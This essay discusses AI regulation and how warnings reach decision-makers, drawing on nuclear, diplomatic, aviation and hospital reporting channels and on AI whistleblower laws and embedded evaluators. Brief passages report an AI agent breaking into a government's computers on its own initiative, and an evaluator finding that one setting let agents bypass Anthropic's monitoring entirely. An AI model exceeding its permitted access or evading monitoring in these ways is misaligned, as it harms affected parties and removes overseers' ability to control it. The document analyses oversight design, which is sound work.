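There are good arguments for this. Rules based on a mistaken idea of the danger can burden useful products while leaving the real danger unaddressed, and they are hard to repeal.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence is not a neutral policy, because the available evidence is systematically biased. Companies choose which findings to disclose. Researchers study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive language, more than slow effects on society. Evidence about unprecedented disasters does not exist until one happens. The companies that would have to obey the rules fund or carry out much of the research.

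They also accuse some opponents of regulation of copying the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to postpone rules. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor who spoke to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Lofgren's letter and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. The passages do sound alike, but people ask for evidence whether their case is weak or strong. The dangers of tobacco and climate change also turned out to be real, and a fair test would include calls for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. In 1965, researchers already had extensive data linking smoking to cancer, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe rests largely on forecasts and laboratory tests.

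Their more persuasive argument is that the need for evidence depends on the type of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what companies may build or sell, from process regulation, which makes them test, document and report. It makes sense to demand strong evidence for substantive regulation, but demanding it for process regulation is close to circular, because the government would get the evidence through those rules.

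Suppose, again with invented figures, that legislators see a 1 percent chance that AI is very dangerous, in which case there is a one in 20 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Otherwise they expect no disaster. A strict law that would prevent the disaster costs $5 billion. Its expected benefit is $500 million, so they should reject it. A reporting law costs $50 million and would reveal whether the danger is real. If it is, they can then pass the strict law and come out $45 billion ahead on average. A 1 percent chance of that gain is worth $450 million, nine times the cost of the reporting law. The reporting law would still be worth passing if it revealed a real danger only one time in five. A legislator can therefore think the evidence far too weak to justify SB 1047 and still have good reason to vote for something like SB 53.

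The calculation assumes that the reports arrive in time, that somebody reads them, and that legislators would act on what they learned. A legislature that passes a reporting law to avoid a harder decision may ignore the reports too.

The two camps are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. In their article, Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, but they also called for testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that the article gave regulators no specific role in this work and set goals so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had met them.

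Some of the missing evidence now exists. When Casado wrote, an AI agent breaking into a government's computers on its own initiative was hypothetical, but by September 2026 Albanese had announced a real case. The breach shows that companies can lose control of an agent for a few hours with minor consequences. It is much weaker evidence about mass casualties, which would require far more harmful abilities and the failure of many other safeguards. It still led a government to plan the kind of reporting law that Casper and colleagues had asked for, but the government knew about the breach only because OpenAI had chosen to send an e-mail.

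## Routes that carry a warning past the usual intermediaries

Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach from a single e-mail in a mailbox that staff checked once a day. When a warning has only one way to reach a decision-maker, one careless or frightened person can stop it. Regulators, diplomats and airlines have therefore set up ways to raise warnings outside the ordinary chain of command, some of them half a century ago. AI companies and legislators are now setting up their own.

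### The arithmetic of a second route

With five intermediaries who each have an 80 percent chance of passing it on intact, the dam engineer's warning has a chance of about 0.33 of reaching the minister intact. If the engineer also sends it by a second route of the same length, the minister misses it only when both routes fail:

chance that at least one copy arrives intact = 1 − (1 − 0.33)² = 1 − 0.67² = 0.55

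Adding a third route would raise the chance to 0.70, but shortening the second would raise it more. If the second route had only one intermediary, as reliable as the others, the chance would be 1 − 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.87. With two copies, the minister can also compare versions, and has reason to phone the engineer if a memo is sharp but the summary is reassuring.

The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently. Suppose instead both end at the same deputy minister, who has a 50 percent chance of stopping this warning however it arrives. If each route has a 66 percent chance of getting the warning to the deputy, either one alone still works 33 percent of the time. Together they work 0.5 × (1 − 0.34²), or 44 percent, of the time, and adding more routes to the deputy could not raise that above 50 percent. A shared incentive has the same effect as a shared superior. If everyone on both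 routes earns a bonus for output, they tend to tone down the same warnings.

Dmitry Chernov encountered a second failed route while running seminars for a large industrial company. Site directors sent headquarters little except good news, so senior managers asked the internal security department to gather information separately. A year after the last seminar, a rare machine failure killed dozens of workers in the worst accident in the company's history. Site managers had seen the equipment behaving unexpectedly for months, but neither they nor the security department told headquarters. The department had noticed that site managers might have a conflict of interest in hiring repair contractors, but this did not lead headquarters to order an emergency audit.

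The two routes were formally separate, but both probably depended on what people at the site were willing to say about the machinery. A worker who feared the site director had little reason to confide in a department that investigates misconduct.

### Formal dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff three ways to disagree with their superiors. They can ask to meet any manager, including the chairman. They can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft, or a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has settled its position. A panel examines each DPO, and a senior manager then issues a decision.

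Few staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, or two to three a year, and had issued decisions on 24. In an agency-wide survey, only 15 percent of staff said they would be unwilling to use the process. But 18 percent worried that using it could harm their careers and 46 percent were unsure, so at most 36 percent believed it would not.

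The agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed DPOs and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said it had fully considered them, and six had received an award. However, the survey left out anyone who had resigned, and people who felt badly treated were probably more likely to leave.

Other surveys were much less favourable. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey by the agency's enforcement office of staff who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 percent thought managers had fully considered their views before deciding. The agency's inspector general substantiated several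 complaints about performance reviews. According to Utility Dive, everyone who answered a similar survey in 2016 felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion.

These surveys may have covered different mixtures of people. A non-concurrence may cause more resentment than a DPO, because objecting to a draft holds up colleagues who are trying to finish it. The groups were also tiny. When the NRC released a study of reprisals, it redacted the response figures because readers might have worked out who had said what. Feeling passed over is not proof of retaliation, but a colleague who is deciding whether to speak up will hear the story without the evidence needed to judge it.

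An audit in 2000, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some cases had dragged on for years and that staff strongly believed filing a case would harm their careers. About 25 years later, the process was still on the agenda at a workshop with former commissioners and staff, summarised in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

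The NRC's 2014 figures also omit how many of the 24 decisions changed the agency's position. A channel can work without changing any positions, because it is meant to keep warnings from being blocked, and the people at the top may still overrule them. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a DPO arguing that the plant should shut until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency examined his case and rejected it, but his superiors had to answer him, and the NRC publishes summaries of such decisions so that outsiders can judge them.

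### The State Department's dissent channel

The State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can use it to send a message to the department's policy planning staff and the secretary of state's office, even if the ambassador objects. The department's rules require a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals.

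In July 2021, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul used the dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to ask for a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, read the cable. Kabul fell about a month later, earlier than the cable had suggested, and the evacuation was chaotic. The channel had carried a specific warning, with a rough date and a requested action, to the right person within days, but a reply that took the full 60 working days would have come too late. Dissent channels suit arguments about long-running policy better than emergencies.

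The rule against reprisals also has limits. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The president's spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The State Department keeps most dissent messages confidential, so outsiders can't count how often they have changed a policy or damaged a career.

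### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but had no route for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response and, in 1976, handed it to NASA. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, while NASA had no power over them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions, and they remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. When a report points to an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.

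The regulator also rewards reporting by waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Levitt and Snyder's model requires this kind of reward for bad news, and the waiver costs the government very little.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It has far more potential users than the NRC's process, but they probably also risk less by reporting. A pilot who reports a confusing chart contradicts nobody and may escape a fine, whereas an NRC engineer who files a DPO is telling named superiors that they are wrong.

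The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about a runway may mean more danger or more conscientious pilots. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and radar also improved over that period, so nobody can isolate the effect of the reports.

### Hotlines, fault logs and a pilot project

Companies often begin with an anonymous hotline. A safety manager told Chernov and colleagues that one oil company opened a line for more than 11,000 staff and received three calls in a year, the most serious about missing drinking water on a rig. The manager concluded that either the company was virtually perfect or the hotline didn't work. Another manager estimated that 80 to 90 percent of anonymous messages at the mining companies he knew were personal grievances.

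A second route adds little if people are unlikely to use it. If the dam engineer were certain to use the short second route, the chance of the warning arriving intact would rise from 33 percent to 87 percent. With only a 10 percent chance of the engineer using it, the figure rises to 38 percent.

Filtering out grievances can also bring back the original problem of warnings not reaching decision-makers. One chief executive told the safety managers who monitored a hotline to inform him of a problem only after it had been reported three times. That rule would hold back the warning about the spillway chain if the engineer called only once and nobody else had noticed the rust.

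At one power company, equipment operators had to enter every fault in an electronic log that anyone in the company could read. The system notified their superiors at once. Managers could disagree with an entry, but nobody could delete it. Logging faults was part of the job, so operators didn't have to decide whether to risk speaking up. The manager who described the system recalled several entries that had revealed problems which could have led to serious accidents.

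A log can fail because it has too many entries. Staff at a metals plant recorded 12,000 risks, but nobody ranked them. Managers could not find the dangerous ones among the trivial, and the plant closed the project. Some companies avoid this by ranking risks at every level. At one company, each site agrees on its ten worst risks every month, and every quarter a company-wide committee picks ten from those lists for senior management. This keeps the list short, but it also gives people a chance to drop an awkward risk at each round of selection.

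Chernov and his co-authors tested a set of such measures at four sites of one industrial company, with more than 400 managers and staff. Within a few months, employees and line managers disclosed seven risks that they thought could kill people, close a plant for a long time or seriously damage the environment. They also disclosed 104 lesser problems, most of which the company fixed. The project had no comparison sites, its designers judged the results, and the company's leaders had volunteered for it. But it does show that people at those sites knew of serious hazards and were willing to describe them once senior managers asked and promised to act.

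### Formats that leave less room for softening

A warning can reach the right person and still be vague. Hospitals have the most experience with using fixed formats to prevent this. In one format, called SBAR, a nurse phoning a doctor states the situation, the background, an assessment of what is wrong and a recommendation. The recommendation matters most for junior staff, because including it every time makes it routine to ask a superior for something.

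Two studies give an idea of the benefit. De Meester and colleagues (2013) introduced SBAR on 16 wards of a Belgian hospital. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose, as one would expect if nurses were getting doctors to act sooner. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a longer format called I-PASS at nine North American children's hospitals, where doctors used it to hand over patients at the end of a shift. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3.

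Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the gain, and the number of deaths in the Belgian study was small. I-PASS also came with training and observation. One of its steps would be easy to copy elsewhere. The person receiving the message repeats it in their own words, so the sender can hear what is missing. With this step, Sherman Kent's board would have learned almost immediately that its readers took "serious possibility" to mean low odds.

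In a hospital, a "crash call" summons help to a collapsing patient without going through the usual hierarchy. In *When Politeness Dilutes Risk*, the security researcher Vsevolod Shabad proposes something similar for company boards. Above a defined level of danger, staff would stop using diplomatic language and write to the board separately from routine reports. They would have to state what is failing, what will happen if nothing changes, and what action they need and by when.

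That covers four of the five parts of a warning but omits the likelihood. A board that receives a crash call about the spillway chain would learn that the dam could wash out, but not whether the odds were one in ten or one in 10,000. Adding a line for the probability would fix this, though lawyers may object. A safety consultant told Chernov and colleagues that company lawyers sometimes advise against recording how likely a serious event is and how much it would cost to prevent, presumably because a court might later read both figures.

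Shabad offers the crash call as an experiment, and it has no results yet. He also suggests a test of existing reports, in which a director who missed the meeting reads the last three risk papers without their cover sheets and ranks them by urgency. If the ranking doesn't match what later turned out to be critical, the papers are obscuring what matters. Three papers are too few to prove much, and hindsight affects the result, but the test takes very little effort.

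In 1959 the US government created CRITIC, a system for sending intelligence about immediate threats to the president and other senior officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a declassified report that CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. By 1979 any official could write such a message, and an automated system sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. Sending a message to everyone at once prevents each reader from editing it for the next. However, only the NSA had authority to transmit the messages, so someone there could still block a warning.

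### Who may report what about AI

California's governor asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report's main principles included protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting harmful events. It argued that both would reveal things companies don't disclose themselves. SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, contains a version of each, as does the EU's AI Act. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect staff throughout the United States.

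| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for staff | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act | The company may not retaliate or enforce a gagging clause, and the employee can sue |
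| SB 53, for companies | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| EU AI Act, for staff | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the Act | The employer or a public authority | A ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer |
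| EU AI Act, for companies | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress or the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

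SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with the company's directors at least once a quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring had used such a channel, the board would probably have heard their concern within about three months. The concern would then have gone beyond the executives, though three months is a long time when staff are already running the tests.

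The two employees might have had trouble qualifying for protection if they had gone to the attorney general, because they would have needed to work on the gravest risks and have reasonable cause to believe that weak monitoring created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Before an accident, an engineer can often truthfully say only that nobody is monitoring for danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests loosening a similar test in federal law to require only a reasonable belief that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. A looser test would protect more warnings, including mistaken ones.

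The duty on companies also has a gap, because most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the law did not apply. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone to a California office that has no duty to tell the Australian government.

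Legal protection is slow and comes after the event. An employee who loses a job has to bring a case and may wait years for back pay, while colleagues see only that the person has gone. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical AI project under US government control, proposes a channel that must resolve concerns, not just record them. A representative would argue the employee's case, so the employee could stay anonymous and managers could still ask questions.

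### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can also carry warnings, and they don't depend on the company they are assessing for promotion. In an embedded assessment, they work in the company's offices with roughly an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

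In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. METR said some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the flaws, which had left some agents unmonitored.

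The warning travelled quickly because the evaluator handed a reproducible fault to people who wanted to know about it. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The evaluators give their findings to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and accountable for the response.
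2. If a concern is serious or remains unresolved, they take it to the board or another oversight body.
3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

Each step addresses a weakness in the one before. The safety lead may want to play down an embarrassing finding or may lack the authority to delay a release, and the board may be too close to management. The third step is the least certain because, while the arrangement is voluntary, companies that fear it may refuse to host evaluators. The paper does not specify how serious a finding must be before it moves up, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to set that threshold high.

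Evaluators can pass on other people's warnings as well as their own. Staff may tell an evaluator about concerns they have never raised with management. But staff may also speak more carefully when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluator can't see.

The value of the arrangement depends heavily on the contract. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed findings at least quarterly and state whether any deletion affects their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised evaluators continuous access, and OpenAI's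 Sam Altman has promised access like an employee's.

### Auditors that six companies have promised

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

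An internal safety team is another route only if it can report directly to senior decision-makers. NASA's safety staff had little independence before the loss of Columbia, because the programmes they checked also paid them. Some industrial companies have their monitoring staff report directly to the board and pay an outside assessor to check the staff's work.

Outside auditors face a similar problem, because the company that pays them can hire somebody else next year. Charnock and colleagues list partial remedies from banking, nuclear power and accounting. Auditors can rotate between companies, disclose their financial and personal ties, and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. No payment should depend on the result. Rotation is difficult because each new team has to learn the company's systems, and few people have the skills. A law making audits compulsory could remove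 more of the financial pressure, because a company could then change its auditor but not go without one. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to commission an independent audit every year.

### The price of more routes

Extra routes carry mistaken warnings as readily as correct ones. If most warnings are false alarms, a channel that doubles their number may leave an executive with less time, and perhaps less patience, for each. Ranking reports before they reached the top worked for the industrial companies, but whoever ranks them becomes an intermediary. An organisation can limit the damage by keeping the original reports where the decision-maker can read them and by having someone outside the chain check a sample of the low-ranked ones.

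Confidentiality protects the person who sends a warning but makes that person harder for the recipient to question. A minister can't ask an anonymous engineer how likely a failure is. In aviation, NASA's analysts solve this by questioning reporters before removing their names, but that works only because reporters trust NASA to keep their identities secret. Companies also worry that a court may force the disclosure of documents they have shared with evaluators. Letting evaluators read sensitive records on site, without taking copies, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

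Bypassing site managers can also damage the ordinary route. Managers who expect headquarters to go around them may start coaching their staff. One executive told Chernov and colleagues about managers who gave workers a list of questions the visiting bosses might ask, sometimes with recommended answers. Most interviewees thought senior managers should still speak to workers without the site manager present, but should then raise the problem with that manager, provide money to fix it and not reprimand them.

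A company may receive only three calls a year through its reporting channel because it is safe or because its workers are afraid to call. It could find out which by comparing the calls with a source that doesn't depend on workers' willingness to speak up, such as a random inspection or a fault log. If inspectors find ten serious faults that workers knew about but hadn't reported, the company needs to find out why before it opens another hotline.
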